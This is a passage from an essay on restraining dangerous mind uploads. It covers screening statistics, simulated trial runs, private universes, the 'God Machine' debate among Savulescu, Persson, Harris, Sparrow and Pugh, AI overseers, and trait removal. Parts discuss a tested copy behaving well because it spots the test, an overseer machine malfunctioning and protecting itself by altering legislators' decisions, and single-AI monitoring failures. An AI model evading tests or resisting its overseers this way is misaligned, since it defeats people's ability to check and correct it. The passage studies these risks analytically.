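Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, 0.15 with psychopathy and −0.01 with narcissism, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Machiavellianism therefore accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in approval. Disgust about sex (−0.32) and willingness to sacrifice one person for many (0.26) were better predictors.

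The researchers registered a prediction about psychopathy in advance, but that link was weak and stopped being significant after a small change to their statistical model. They then tried Machiavellianism instead, which fitted better and held up across several versions of the model. Because they chose that analysis after seeing the data, another study would need to confirm the result.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that antisocial people might adopt mind uploading disproportionately. The study doesn't really test this, because the researchers asked people to judge a fictional scientist and never asked whether they would upload themselves. In the story, the scientist goes ahead on his own partly because permits for human experiments would take too long, so manipulative participants may have been approving of his disregard for the rules rather than of uploading itself. Who got uploaded would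 also depend on money, health and whoever ran the programme.

Even if the correlation did carry over to volunteering, the effect would be modest. Suppose that manipulativeness and support for uploading both followed a bell curve, and that the tenth of the population most in favour of uploading volunteered. The most manipulative 1 percent of the population would then make up about 2 percent of the volunteers, so screeners would still be looking for a small minority.

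### Screening instead of altering

Screening out dangerous people before uploading would avoid the need to alter anyone, but when dangerous people are rare, even a good test flags mostly safe people. Suppose a million people apply and 1 percent of them, or 10,000, are dangerous. A test that correctly identifies 90 percent of dangerous applicants (its sensitivity) and 90 percent of safe ones (its specificity) would flag 9,000 dangerous people and 99,000 safe ones. Only one in twelve of those flagged would be dangerous. The test would also miss 1,000 dangerous people, and operators could copy any of them after uploading.

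A second, equally accurate test, given to everyone flagged by the first, would cut the number flagged to 18,000, of whom 8,100 would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous people missed would rise to 1,900. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a convincing liar might well fool both.

Real tests are much less accurate. In a 2012 *BMJ* paper, Seena Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of risk assessment tools covering 24,827 people. Tools designed to predict violence correctly identified 92 percent of the people who went on to be violent but only 36 percent of those who did not. OxRec, which Fazel's group developed from the records of Swedish prisoners and published in 2016, uses factors such as age, previous violent crime and drug misuse. It correctly identified 76 percent of the people who reoffended violently within a year of release and 61 percent of those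 who did not. The table applies these figures to the same million applicants.

| Test | Flagged | Dangerous among those flagged | Dangerous people missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothetical, 90% sensitive and 90% specific | 108,000 | 9,000 (8.3%) | 1,000 |
| Violence tools pooled by Fazel and colleagues | 642,800 | 9,200 (1.4%) | 800 |
| OxRec, violence within one year | 393,700 | 7,600 (1.9%) | 2,400 |

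The last two rows are only illustrations, because researchers measured the tools' accuracy mostly in prisoners and psychiatric patients. Most ordinary applicants have no convictions, so the tools would probably flag fewer of them but miss more of the dangerous ones. Some of their items, such as drug misuse, would also mean little for an emulation.

Choosing a different tool would not help much. Yang, Wong and Coid compared nine tools in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2010 and found that they predicted violence about equally well, and only moderately. The exception was the part of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised that scores shallow emotion, lack of remorse and manipulation, which did no better than chance among men. A record of past offences seems to predict violence better than a cold personality does, which is a problem for anyone hoping to screen for callousness.

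These tools also predict the wrong kind of harm. They estimate whether someone with little power will assault somebody over the next few years, whereas the main worry about emulations is what they would do with a great deal of power. Someone could pass every such test and still become a tyrant. Althaus and Baumann study a more relevant risk, malevolence, which is their term for traits like those of the worst dictators. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published their essay, recommends developing measures of malevolence that candidates cannot manipulate, which clearly rules out questionnaires that ask people whether they enjoy manipulating others.

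### Whom to upload first

Screening works much better for choosing a few people than for judging everyone who applies. If a programme picks 100 people at random from the million, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is dangerous. If it picks them from those the hypothetical test has cleared, the chance falls to about 11 percent. With the pooled accuracy of real violence tools, it would be about 20 percent. The programme would turn away hundreds of thousands of safe applicants, but that matters less when there are only 100 places. This supports Shulman's advice to select, test and cultivate the first emulations carefully, especially if copies of them later fill most jobs.

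*Uploading Brain into Computer* has the most detailed proposal for choosing whom to upload, based partly on how astronauts and organ-transplant patients are selected. The programme would accept only informed volunteers aged 21 to 65, and look for people who are friendly, charitable and averse to conflict, and who care more about other people's welfare than about power. Ideally it would upload several people from different cultures. The paper also suggests starting with a team of AI safety researchers, who could work on safeguards and reduce the risk from any one emulation that went wrong.

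Selection would have three stages:

- Applicants give their age, background and medical history, and write a short essay on why they want to be uploaded.
- Those who qualify take personality tests, which the organisers deliberately make long and tedious to put off anyone who isn't serious.
- The remaining candidates live with one another and the research team for as long as the budget allows, while the researchers watch how they behave.

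The paper doesn't estimate how accurate these methods would be. Living together should reveal more than a questionnaire does, but a calculating person could be pleasant for a year to win a form of immortality. The tedious tests might even favour such people, since they reward patience in pursuit of a goal. Someone who avoids conflict may also be a poor choice if the danger is a population of copies that never refuses an order.

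*Uploading Brain into Computer* would also exclude anyone with a violent conviction, a serious brain injury or a diagnosis such as schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or antisocial personality disorder. Most people with severe mental illness are not violent, so this would exclude many harmless people. That may be acceptable for the first few places in a risky experiment, but it would be much harder to defend if uploading became the usual way to avoid death.

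### Trial runs of a copy

Operators could run a copy of the candidate in a simulated world and see what it did, which is a kind of test no psychologist has ever been able to run. Shulman suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while reading the state of the software directly. Salamon describes testing someone repeatedly from the same saved state.

This would probably predict better than a questionnaire because it would measure what the candidate did rather than what they said about themselves. Each run would start from the same save, so the candidate could not learn from earlier tests. Operators could also create conditions that existing tools leave out, such as by giving the copy control of a simulated company or police force and letting it believe that nobody could stop it. Nobody has measured how much better such a test would be.

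The copy might guess that it was being tested, since it would have all the candidate's memories, probably including the consent form. A cautious person who suspected a test might behave well because of it. Operators could hide the test better, but deceiving a mind that may well be conscious raises ethical problems. If they discarded every copy that misbehaved and kept the rest, they would be selecting for skill at spotting tests as well as for decency.

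Rare failures would be hard to rule out. If a copy did no harm in 1,000 varied and independent trials, the operators could be 95 percent confident only that it would do harm in fewer than about 0.3 percent of such situations. That would be reassuring for one person, but a million copies each facing one such situation could still commit up to about 3,000 harmful acts. Repeating the same trial would add little evidence, because the copy would probably do much the same thing each time.

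People also change over time, so to learn what a candidate would be like after thirty years, operators would have to run a copy for thirty years of its own time. Early emulations would probably run no faster than real time, so this test would take at least thirty years. Shulman's superorganisms would avoid the problem by letting each copy work only briefly before replacing it with a new one from the tested save. The prediction would stay reliable only because no copy would live long enough to change.

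A trial run also cannot keep a dangerous person from being uploaded, because the upload has to exist before it can be tested. The scanning methods now envisaged would already have destroyed the candidate's biological brain. If the copy proved dangerous, the operators would still have to decide whether to restrain it, alter it or leave it switched off.

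## Leaving the mind intact while an AI restrains it

An overseer that leaves a dangerous emulation's mind alone can still control how much computing power the emulation gets, what world it lives in and which of its decisions take effect. These controls differ greatly in how much the overseer must know about the person and how much the person loses.

Suppose an emulation called Martin believes his former business partner, Owen, cheated him out of everything he had. Owen never uploaded and is still biological. Martin has no diagnosis and no criminal record, but he has been thinking about killing Owen for two years.

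### Limits on copying, speed and self-modification

The mildest restraint removes only the powers that software adds to a human mind. The law might limit Martin to a single copy running at normal speed and forbid anyone, including him, to edit his file. Dearnaley would require roughly this of emulations that refuse closer supervision.

To enforce such a law, an overseer would have to know where each emulation was running, how much processor time it was using and what had changed its data. It wouldn't need to know what anyone was thinking. Most of the work would resemble the accounting data centres already do to bill customers.

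Edits are harder to police than copies because a healthy emulation changes all the time. Martin's synapses change whenever he learns something, so the overseer couldn't just check that his file matched last week's. It would have to confirm that each change came from his own learning. Someone would also have to decide what counts as an outside change. A simulated glass of wine alters his brain chemistry for an evening, and a simulated hormone treatment could change his temperament permanently.

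A complete ban on copying would also forbid backups, so a hardware fault could kill an emulation. The law would more likely allow stored copies but only one running copy. The overseer would then have to guard the stored copies, because a thief could use one to start a second Martin. The limits would also have to bind employers and hardware owners, since they could copy Martin without asking him.

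Human courts would be too slow for any emulation that was allowed to run fast. A case that took three months would last 25 years for a defendant running at a hundred times normal speed. An AI legal system could hear the case at the defendant's pace, or the overseer could pause the defendant until the hearing. He wouldn't experience the wait, but his friends' lives and his work would have continued without him.

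Limits on copying would matter even if every emulation were peaceful. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss how mass-produced digital minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. For example, if every copy of a person had a vote, someone could win an election by copying themselves enough times.

Under these limits Martin keeps his whole mind and can do nearly everything a biological person can, including murder. The limits would stop him from raising an army of a thousand copies of himself, but he could still kill someone on his own. The police would have to catch him in the ordinary way, and they are not very good at stopping a first offender who has told nobody his plans. He would be about as dangerous as he was before he uploaded. A society that tolerates that risk from biological people might reasonably tolerate it from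 him.

The weak point is any computer the overseer cannot inspect. At first there would be few places to hide an emulation, because running one would take tens of thousands of processors. But if better hardware and software halved the requirement every two years, an emulation that once needed 40,000 processors would need only about 40 after twenty years, and many small companies could run one without anyone noticing. The limits would therefore become harder to enforce as emulations went from being slow and rare to being numerous enough to pose a serious danger.

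### A world with nobody else in it

Another way to protect Owen is to put Martin in a separate world. Yampolskiy (2019) proposes in *Personal Universes* that each person get their own simulated universe, run by a superintelligent AI that keeps adjusting it to that person's wishes. The resident could be a king, a slave or "a malevolent actor", because the other inhabitants would be software characters that feel nothing.

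Yampolskiy designed this for a different problem. Many researchers want advanced AI to act on human values, but people's values conflict, and there may be no way to merge them without sacrificing somebody's interests. If everyone has a separate universe, nobody has to merge those values. The proposal makes the large assumption that an AI can already learn accurately what each person wants.

Residents could be emulations or biological people with robots looking after their bodies. Yampolskiy thinks emulations would be easier to back up and to reset to an earlier state of memory, while biological residents would probably have a stronger claim to remain the same person. The universes would also have an "undo button" for actions that residents regret.

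In his own universe, Martin could find a character who looked and talked like Owen and kill him, and the real Owen would be unharmed. The overseer would have to make the world convincing and keep Martin's actions from affecting anything outside it, but it would not have to predict when he was about to turn violent or understand why. Martin would keep his grudge, his temper and even the freedom to act on them, but he would lose contact with every real person he knew, including those he loved.

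He might also refuse to go. Martin wants Owen dead, and killing a character would not give him that if he knew it was only a character. Yampolskiy claims that personal universes are better for everyone except people who value making things worse for others, and Martin is one of them. Yampolskiy expects some people with extreme preferences to try to sabotage other universes, or the physical world they all depend on. He thinks the physical world should be easier to secure once most people have left it, but leaves how to secure it to future work.

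Yampolskiy would deal with residents' unhappiness at living in a fake world by making them forget that it is fake. This would probably also solve the problem of Martin's revenge while leaving his violence untouched. But it would not be restraint, because an operator would have to remove his memory of moving in and perhaps prevent him from working out the truth later.

Living in this world would change him too. People learn to control themselves partly because others object when they don't. Someone who had gotten his way for fifty years would probably be harder to live with than when he went in, and nobody could safely let him out. Yampolskiy does allow for worlds that challenge their residents, and for residents who visit one another or share a universe, with a "divorce" option if it goes badly. An overseer would presumably have to keep visitors out of Martin's world.

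### Victims inside the simulation

A killer can act out violence in a private universe without hurting anyone only if the characters there have no feelings. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, warn that a suitable environment for one mind would require many other potentially sentient beings, from the characters the resident meets to subroutines in the software. If they are sentient, the killer could have more victims in his private universe than in the world he left.

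The most convincing characters might be the most likely to feel something. Arbital's *Mindcrime* explains that the best model for predicting a human's behavior may be so detailed that it is itself a person. Martin worked with Owen for years and would notice if the Owen character got an old joke wrong. If the software copied Owen's brain closely enough to get every joke right, Martin would be killing an emulation of Owen.

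There may be a way around this, because software can imitate a person without emulating them. The AI running the universe could play Owen much as an actor plays a murder victim. Nobody can currently settle whether an AI playing a terrified man would feel any terror, but it seems less likely to feel it than an emulation of Owen.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy suggest a partial remedy: making the resident perceive indicators of how much the characters may be suffering, which they describe as literal empathy through enhanced cognition. This might well restrain a careless person who had assumed that the characters felt nothing. But a sadist would see from the same indicators that he was succeeding in causing suffering. Giving the resident this new sense would also slightly alter his mind, which the universe was supposed to leave intact.

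### The God Machine

An overseer could instead let Martin live among other people and step in only when he decided to kill one of them. *Moral enhancement, freedom and the God Machine* (2012), by the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, contains the best-known version of this idea, applied to biological people. They argue that human moral instincts evolved in small groups with simple tools and are inadequate in a world with nuclear and biological weapons, so scientists should look for drugs and other biomedical means of making people more altruistic and fair. Critics replied that such treatments would destroy freedom, and the God Machine is a thought experiment about how much freedom people would actually lose.

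The story is set in 2050. Engineers have modified the neurons of human embryos so that each neuron sends a signal when it fires and responds to light from outside. A worldwide network carries the signals to the God Machine, an immensely powerful, self-learning computer that monitors the thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions of every human being. It can change any of them within nanoseconds without anyone feeling it.

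The machine leaves people alone almost all the time and acts only to prevent great harm, serious injustice or deeply immoral behaviour. To prevent a murder, it waits until someone has formed the intention to kill and will inevitably carry it out, and then changes that person's mind. It ignores minor lies and infidelities. When people disagree about whether it should also prevent adultery and cheating in exams, the machine itself decides to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons then close.

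People in the story know that the machine exists, but not how often it acts. By 2050 it rarely does, because moral enhancement has made most people so altruistic and fair that they almost never choose to do wrong. Some who value freedom highly take extra moral training and therapy to get rid of their bad intentions, so that the machine never intervenes in their choices.

Under the God Machine, a would-be killer notices only that he no longer wants to kill. If Martin lived under it, he might decide one evening to kill Owen and then feel revolted at the thought of killing anybody. Like the would-be killer in the story, he would credit his moral education. The next morning he would still believe that Owen had ruined him, and in a month he might again decide to kill him.

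Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a slightly different machine. It acts when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit an atrocity such as murder, torture or rape, but it ignores petty theft. It may make the person forget the whole thing instead of changing their mind.

### What the machine would have to know

Emulation would make part of this story easy, because an overseer could read and change Martin's parameters without modified neurons or light signals. Interpreting those parameters would be hard. The overseer would have to tell a decision to kill from a daydream about killing, a plot for a thriller or the unwanted images that torment some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Savulescu and Persson simply suppose that a sufficiently powerful computer could do this.

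The overseer would also have to predict what Martin was going to do, since the machine of 2012 acts only when the killing has become inevitable, and many people decide to do something terrible but change their minds before acting. The most direct method would be to run a copy of Martin slightly ahead of him. But the copy would be a person too, and the overseer would presumably delete it afterward. A cruder model would avoid this but make more mistakes, and by Arbital's reasoning, a model good enough to be reliable might also be a person.

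Suppose an overseer watched a million emulations, checked a hundred decisions a day for each of them and wrongly intervened in one harmless decision in a million. That is far more accurate than any test of human intentions, yet it would still alter the minds of about 100 innocent people every day. Unlike someone wrongly imprisoned, they wouldn't complain, because they wouldn't know it had happened. The overseer would have to record every intervention for somebody else to review, and even then the reviewer would see only a decision that was never carried out, with no crime to compare it with.

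### The freedom to fall

The philosopher John Harris has been the main critic of Savulescu and Persson's programme. His *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) takes its argument from *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that people who cannot choose to do wrong do not choose to do right either, so they lose both their freedom and their virtue. He does not object to making people better through upbringing, education and clearer thinking. He thinks that laws and moral arguments give people reasons not to do wrong, which is very different from making wrongdoing impossible.

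Savulescu and Persson reply that the God Machine would take away very little freedom. Anyone who chose to act decently would do so without interference, and the law already forbids the acts the machine would prevent. They admit that the loss is real for would-be criminals, but think that having no victims of serious crime easily outweighs it. They add that people could connect themselves to the machine voluntarily, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. His earlier order expressed his considered judgement better than his later shouts to untie him. But they concede that criminals would be unlikely to volunteer, so some people would have to be connected against their will.

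Much of the later argument concerns people the machine never acts on. Persson and Savulescu adapt an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Suppose you have a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. You think it over and decide rightly on your own, so the mechanism never acts. You had the same reasons as someone without the mechanism, and you seem to deserve the same credit. Similarly, a man who happily stays in a room, not knowing that somebody has locked the door, stays there freely.

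Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that freedoms matter even to people who never use them. If a government secretly cancels your passport, you have lost something even if you never try to travel. Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers for the security of knowing they can end their lives if they need to. If someone secretly replaced the pills with sugar, these people would lose that security, even if they died naturally without trying to take the pills. Harris also thinks the God Machine would wrong him if it erased his Italian while he slept, even if he never tried to speak the language again.

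These examples are compatible. Frankfurt's shows that a person can act freely, and deserve praise, without having had an alternative, while the passport shows that losing an alternative can still be a loss. Owen's sister has never wanted to kill anyone, so under the God Machine she would be as good a person as before but have one fewer option. A passport is valuable because people have good reasons to travel, but it is hard to see what she would lose by being unable to torture a child. Persson and Savulescu call the value of that freedom vanishingly small compared with the harm to victims.

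Harris's reply would be stronger if the machine blocked acts that people might have good reason to commit, as it would under the 2012 threshold, which covered every imprisonable act. In the United States in the 1850s, anyone who hid an escaped slave risked up to six months in prison, so the God Machine would have made the people who ran safe houses change their minds and feel good about it. Persson and Savulescu acknowledge that the machine goes further than the law, because people can break a law but cannot do what the machine prevents. They think the horror of the acts justifies this. That seems right for murder and torture, but a list of forbidden acts justified this way would have to be much shorter than the criminal code.

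Harris also objects that people under the machine could not learn from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that they could still learn from smaller ones, such as tax evasion, and that nobody should have to die for someone else's moral education. They quote Ivan Karamazov, who asks in Dostoevsky's novel why people should know good and evil when that knowledge requires a child to suffer.

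Other philosophers are similarly divided. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, quotes David DeGrazia's view that good behaviour is extremely important regardless of how free it is, while Bronstein doubts that moral perfection would be worth the loss of autonomy. The God Machine is easier to defend than either remark suggests, because it wouldn't aim at perfection and Martin could still lie, sulk and refuse to pay his debts.

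### Power that nobody uses

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects on political grounds. The philosopher Philip Pettit asks people to imagine a slave whose kind master could stop him from doing whatever he wanted to do, but for now lets him do as he likes. Most people feel that the slave is still not free, because everything he does depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit calls this domination. Sparrow argues that the God Machine dominates everyone in the same way, since the techniques it uses to prevent murder could control any other motive. In his view, everyone under the machine would lose their freedom altogether, Owen's sister as much as Martin.

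The best reply is that power doesn't dominate people who control it. Police officers could arrest almost anyone, but citizens of a decent state are not their slaves, because courts and voters can hold the police accountable. Persson and Savulescu similarly suggest that an elected assembly should regularly review what the machine prevents. If many people started committing an act that the machine had permitted, for example, the assembly would have a stronger case for having the machine prevent it.

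They want some acts permanently forbidden and others permanently permitted, and they suggest setting the machine to interfere with members of the assembly who are about to vote to change this. They defend the idea by pointing out that democracies make mistakes, and cite Hitler's rise to power in Germany in 1933. But this undermines their proposal, because legislators don't really control a machine that can change their minds. If it malfunctioned and began to protect itself, the members might vote to keep it and sincerely believe that they had weighed the evidence.

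Sparrow also questions why anyone should trust people to build a machine for controlling motives if, as Savulescu and Persson maintain, they are too irresponsible to be trusted with the technology they already have. An authoritarian government could use it to make people docile, which would probably be easier than making them good. Sparrow thinks a country would need strong democratic institutions and well-educated citizens before it could safely give its government this power, and that a country with both might not need the machine.

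Sparrow considers the God Machine so far-fetched that we can learn little from it about real drugs or brain surgery. It is less far-fetched for emulations, because whoever runs the hardware could already change their parameters. The operator would dominate Martin, in Pettit's sense, whether or not anyone built a God Machine. The machine might even reduce that domination if it also stopped the operator from tampering with him.

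An overseer's power over Martin depends on what it can do to him as well as how often it acts. One that controls only his processor time has a great deal of power, since it can slow or stop him, but it can't make him glad about it. One that can also edit his decisions could remove his objections to the overseer along with his plan to kill Owen. Sparrow makes an exception for people who choose such control for themselves, a choice that at worst lets an earlier self tyrannise a later one. This would apply to Martin if he had signed up before his quarrel with Owen.

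### Stopping the act or changing the decision

An overseer could stop Martin from killing without changing what he had decided. In *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, Pugh (2017) distinguishes freedom of action, the freedom to do something, from freedom of choice, the freedom to decide to do it. His example is Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which the state puts Alex, a violent young man, through an aversion treatment called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, Alex feels so sick whenever he starts to form a violent intention that he cannot act on it. Pugh points out that this takes away Alex's freedom of action but may leave his motives unchanged. A revised technique that changed Alex's emotions so that he never decided on violence would take away his freedom of choice.

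The God Machine resembles the revised technique because it replaces the decision itself. An overseer of emulations could more easily restrict only actions. Martin's messages and his virtual body's movements all have to pass from the brain model to the rest of the software, and the overseer could block them there. Martin could still decide to kill Owen, but his attempt would have no effect.

Martin would surely prefer the God Machine while it was working, because he would feel that he had done the right thing. If the overseer blocked his command instead, he would be furious and know exactly what had stopped him. But he would keep his intention, remember forming it, and understand his own situation accurately. The overseer would also need less knowledge, because it could judge the message or movement Martin was trying to send without finding a decision among trillions of synapses. It would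 still miss harmful acts that looked innocent from outside, such as a polite email that told an accomplice to go ahead.

Neither method would satisfy Harris. As Pugh reads him, Harris thinks a moral agent's choices have to make a difference in the world, and under any reliable overseer Owen survives whatever Martin decides. Pugh replies that responsibility may require only that it is up to Martin whether he spares Owen voluntarily or the machine has to stop him. Pugh also argues that if freedom matters because people need it to live a flourishing life, it is strange to protect the freedom to murder, since murder ends the victim's chance of such a life.

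Pugh also compares the God Machine with practices that its critics already accept. Prison takes away freedom of action, and some countries keep people locked up after their sentences have ended purely because they seem likely to reoffend. A US naval prison painted its holding cells a shade of pink meant to reduce aggression, without asking the prisoners. According to the parity principle, which Pugh takes from the philosopher Neil Levy, an intervention should be judged by its benefits and drawbacks, not by whether it acts on the brain directly or through the surroundings. Anyone who objects to the God Machine in the name of freedom therefore faces a dilemma. If the freedom is only moderately valuable, preventing murders outweighs it, but if nothing can outweigh it, painting the cells pink may be seriously wrong too.

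The dilemma is less serious for someone who objects to the secrecy. A prisoner can see the wall, argue that he shouldn't be behind it and appeal, and he can at least notice that his cell is pink. Pugh mentions a similar suggestion, that people have the most control over influences they can perceive, but does not assess it. That suggestion would count against the God Machine and in favour of the blocked command, even if both prevented the same number of murders.

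### Whether Martin's mind is still intact

A single intervention by the God Machine barely counts as restraint. Martin's disposition to hate Owen survives, so he can decide again a month later to kill him. If somebody switched the machine off, Martin would be as dangerous as before. But the machine has still altered his mind. Savulescu and Persson say that it does not morally enhance the people it controls, and that their moral identity would come under its authority.

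Owen's sister's mind would be completely intact, because the machine never changes anything in it. She might object to being watched, but that is a separate complaint. Most people would be like her, so a society could have a God Machine and still leave nearly all its members' minds intact. Intactness is a serious question only for people the machine controls often, who are also the people it was built for.

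Each intervention would leave someone like Martin with a memory of having considered murder and recoiled from it. After twenty of these, he would reasonably believe that his conscience kept his hot temper in check, when in fact the AI did. His friends might trust him with their children because of a decency that came from the AI. The version that makes him forget would prevent this false belief, but only by deleting some of his memories.

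After being made to feel revulsion enough times, Martin might also come to recoil from violence without the AI's help. People acquire emotional habits by having the emotions, and an emulation that learned normally would learn from artificial ones too. Most people would probably welcome this change, but the AI would have gradually altered his dispositions without anyone planning it or checking what else was changing. Nobody has tested this, and Martin might instead learn nothing, because a brief emotion with no apparent cause may leave little trace.

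Blocking Martin's commands would change him too. A man who keeps trying to do something and failing may give up and find another interest, or he may become more bitter, and both happen among prisoners. Like most changes in adult life, these would come from his own reactions to a situation he understood. If "intact" means that nobody has edited his thoughts, blocking his commands leaves Martin intact and the God Machine does not. If it means that he will stay the same, that can't be guaranteed under any form of restraint or in ordinary life.

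### When the overseer is wrong

All of these schemes assume that the overseer does what its designers intended. Yampolskiy assumes a well-aligned AI and suggests that if it fails, the damage will be limited to the simulated universe and its inhabitants, which would include any emulation living there. He also worries about the superintelligence that would act as an "operating system" for the physical world and allocate resources among the universes, because its failure could affect everyone.

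Harris thinks a God Machine would be especially hard to trust because no list of instructions could cover every case, so it would have to work out for itself what counted as a serious wrong. He imagines a machine that concludes that the pleasures of sight and sex lead people into temptation, and engineers all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure. The example is extreme, but in Savulescu and Persson's own story the machine also decides which acts to prevent, and nobody seems able to overrule it.

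Persson and Savulescu accept that the machine might malfunction. They answer that billions of people are comfortable with the idea of an all-powerful God who reads their thoughts and permits atrocities, so a machine that prevented atrocities might be more reliable than such a God. This comparison doesn't make the machine any more reliable, though it may explain why the fear of a God Machine is partly instinctive.

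No developer in late 2026 can guarantee that an advanced AI system will act as intended in situations its tests didn't cover. An overseer would face many such situations, because nobody has ever governed emulations. It would also have to keep working for as long as an emulation lived, which could easily be a century. If it had a 1 percent chance of serious failure each year, the chance of at least one such failure in that time would be about 63 percent.

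A single overseer would also concentrate risk, as copying one person does. Thousands of human police officers have different faults, and some will report the others. If the same AI system watched every emulation, a fault in its judgement would appear everywhere at once. Several overseers from different developers would help, as long as they didn't share training data and blind spots. They would also have to react as fast as the emulations they watched.

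How much harm a mistake does depends on the form of restraint. Someone wrongly refused a second copy will notice and can appeal. A wrongly blocked message is a nuisance, or worse if it was a call for help, but the sender knows it didn't go through. Someone sent to a private universe by mistake could appeal only if they remembered there was a world outside. If the God Machine removed a harmless decision by mistake, the person wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

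This favours overseers that can stop an emulation but cannot edit it. If such an overseer suspected that Martin was about to have Owen killed, it could pause him and refer the case to a human or another AI system. The law would have to set a deadline, because a pause that never ends is hard to distinguish from death. If the alarm turned out to be false, an afternoon would have passed in the outside world, but Martin would not have experienced the delay, and he would know whom to complain to.

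## How a dangerous trait could be found and removed, and what else would change

Martin would wake with the same grudge against Owen however long the overseer paused him. In trait removal, operators would try to take away the grudge, or whatever turned it into a plan to kill, so that nobody had to guard him. They would probably work in a loop, defining the trait, looking for what produces it, changing that, and testing the result. Then they would either keep the new version or roll back to the copy they had saved before they started.

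The main reason to think trait removal might work better in software than it ever has in medicine is that Martin's operators could restore him to his earlier state after a failed edit and try something else, whereas a surgeon can't undo a brain operation. However, each failed version of Martin would be a person for as long as it ran.

AI developers already use this kind of loop. *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, an article in the German trade press, describes a system that Anthropic reported on in August 2026. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, looked up existing remedies for a particular fault in a model, proposed and tried a way to train it out, and kept whatever worked. Scores improved on all ten faults that Anthropic measured, with no loss of general ability. According to the article, though, a model can do better on ten defined tests without becoming more reliable outside them. Martin's operators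 would have the same problem, because the loop would remove whatever their definition and tests happened to capture.

### Deciding what to remove

Martin believes that Owen cheated him. He also broods, has a quick temper, and doesn't much care what Owen's death would do to Owen's sister. Any of these might be the trait to remove, though if Owen did cheat him, the belief isn't a fault. If the operators deleted only Martin's wish to kill Owen, he might want to kill the next person who wronged him. If they deleted his ability to hold a grudge, they would protect more people but also change how he responded to every injury for the rest of his life.

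The operators could instead define the trait by behaviour, as the share of provoking situations in which a copy of Martin turns violent. They could measure that share, but many changes would lower it, including ones that made him timid, drowsy or confused. So they would also need to measure everything they wanted to keep, such as how he handles money, what he finds funny and whom he trusts.

### Changing the brain's chemistry

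The crudest method is to change a chemical setting that affects the whole brain, such as how strongly cells respond to serotonin. Operators could do this without knowing where Martin's temper comes from, much as a psychiatrist can prescribe a drug without knowing exactly why it helps.

Some drugs seem to reduce violence. In *The Lancet* in 2014, Seena Fazel and colleagues studied about 82,600 people in Sweden who were prescribed antipsychotics or mood stabilisers, and compared each person's record on and off the medication. Violent crime was 45 percent lower during periods on antipsychotics and 24 percent lower on mood stabilisers, though mood stabilisers seemed to help only people with bipolar disorder. This comparison rules out fixed differences between patients as the cause, but people might take their tablets more regularly when their lives are going better.

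Randomised trials avoid that problem but are much smaller. Emil Coccaro and colleagues gave either fluoxetine, which raises serotonin signalling, or a placebo to 100 people with intermittent explosive disorder, a pattern of outbursts far out of proportion to the provocation. They reported in 2009 that impulsive aggression stopped or nearly stopped in only 46 percent of those who took the drug. Martin, who has been planning for two years, is not impulsive in this sense.

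A drug can also reduce a dangerous trait quickly but suppress harmless desires with it. In a 2020 trial in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Valdemar Landgren and colleagues gave 52 men with pedophilic disorder who had sought help an injection of either a placebo or degarelix, which shuts down testosterone production. Within two weeks, degarelix had lowered a combined score for the risk of abusing a child. But low testosterone dampens sexual desire of every kind, so a man who took the drug might also lose sexual interest in his wife.

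This evidence shows that operators might reduce some kinds of danger without knowing where the dangerous trait is located. It does not show the location, because the drugs reach the entire brain. Software would allow finer control than a pill, since an operator could change the receptors in one group of cells and leave identical receptors elsewhere alone, but the operator would have to know which cells to choose.

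### Changing a circuit

The most direct evidence about which cells matter comes from people who became dangerous after brain damage. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) collected 17 cases in which a previously normal person began to commit crimes after a lesion, a patch of damage caused by, for example, a stroke or tumour. The lesions were in different places, including several parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and no single region was damaged in every case.

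Darby and colleagues then asked whether these sites shared connections. They used brain scans of healthy people to map the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at each lesion site. All 17 sites belonged to one network, which includes regions involved in moral judgement, weighing rewards and understanding other people's minds. It did not include regions linked to empathy and self-control. The pattern differed from that of lesions behind four other disorders, and it also appeared in 23 more cases where the timing of the damage was less certain.

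A larger study, *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (Miller, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found a less uniform pattern in 61 lesions that preceded new aggression, including 29 from patients in the earlier research on crime. Again, no single region was involved in even half the cases. The lesions fell into two groups, with 14 connected to a network that Miller and colleagues associate with motivation and 47 to one they associate with disinhibition, the loss of normal restraint. If that is right, two equally violent people might need quite different edits.

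The mapping method is in dispute. The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* reports on a January 2026 analysis by Martijn van den Heuvel and colleagues, who found that the method produces nearly the same map for any condition, from migraine to psychosis. Every map is built mostly from the same scans of healthy people, so their ordinary wiring obscures whatever is specific to the disorder. When the team placed imaginary lesions at random, they got essentially the same map.

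Askham (2026), in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, reports that users of the method say they already correct for this by comparing their maps with maps of lesions that cause other symptoms. Darby and colleagues made such a comparison, as did Miller and colleagues, who used 716 lesions from 22 other syndromes. Van den Heuvel doubts that any extra test can fix a method that draws all its networks from one reference map. *The origins of evil*, which applied a different technique to the same 17 lesions, found that the lesions' maps overlapped only weakly, by at most 29.4 percent.

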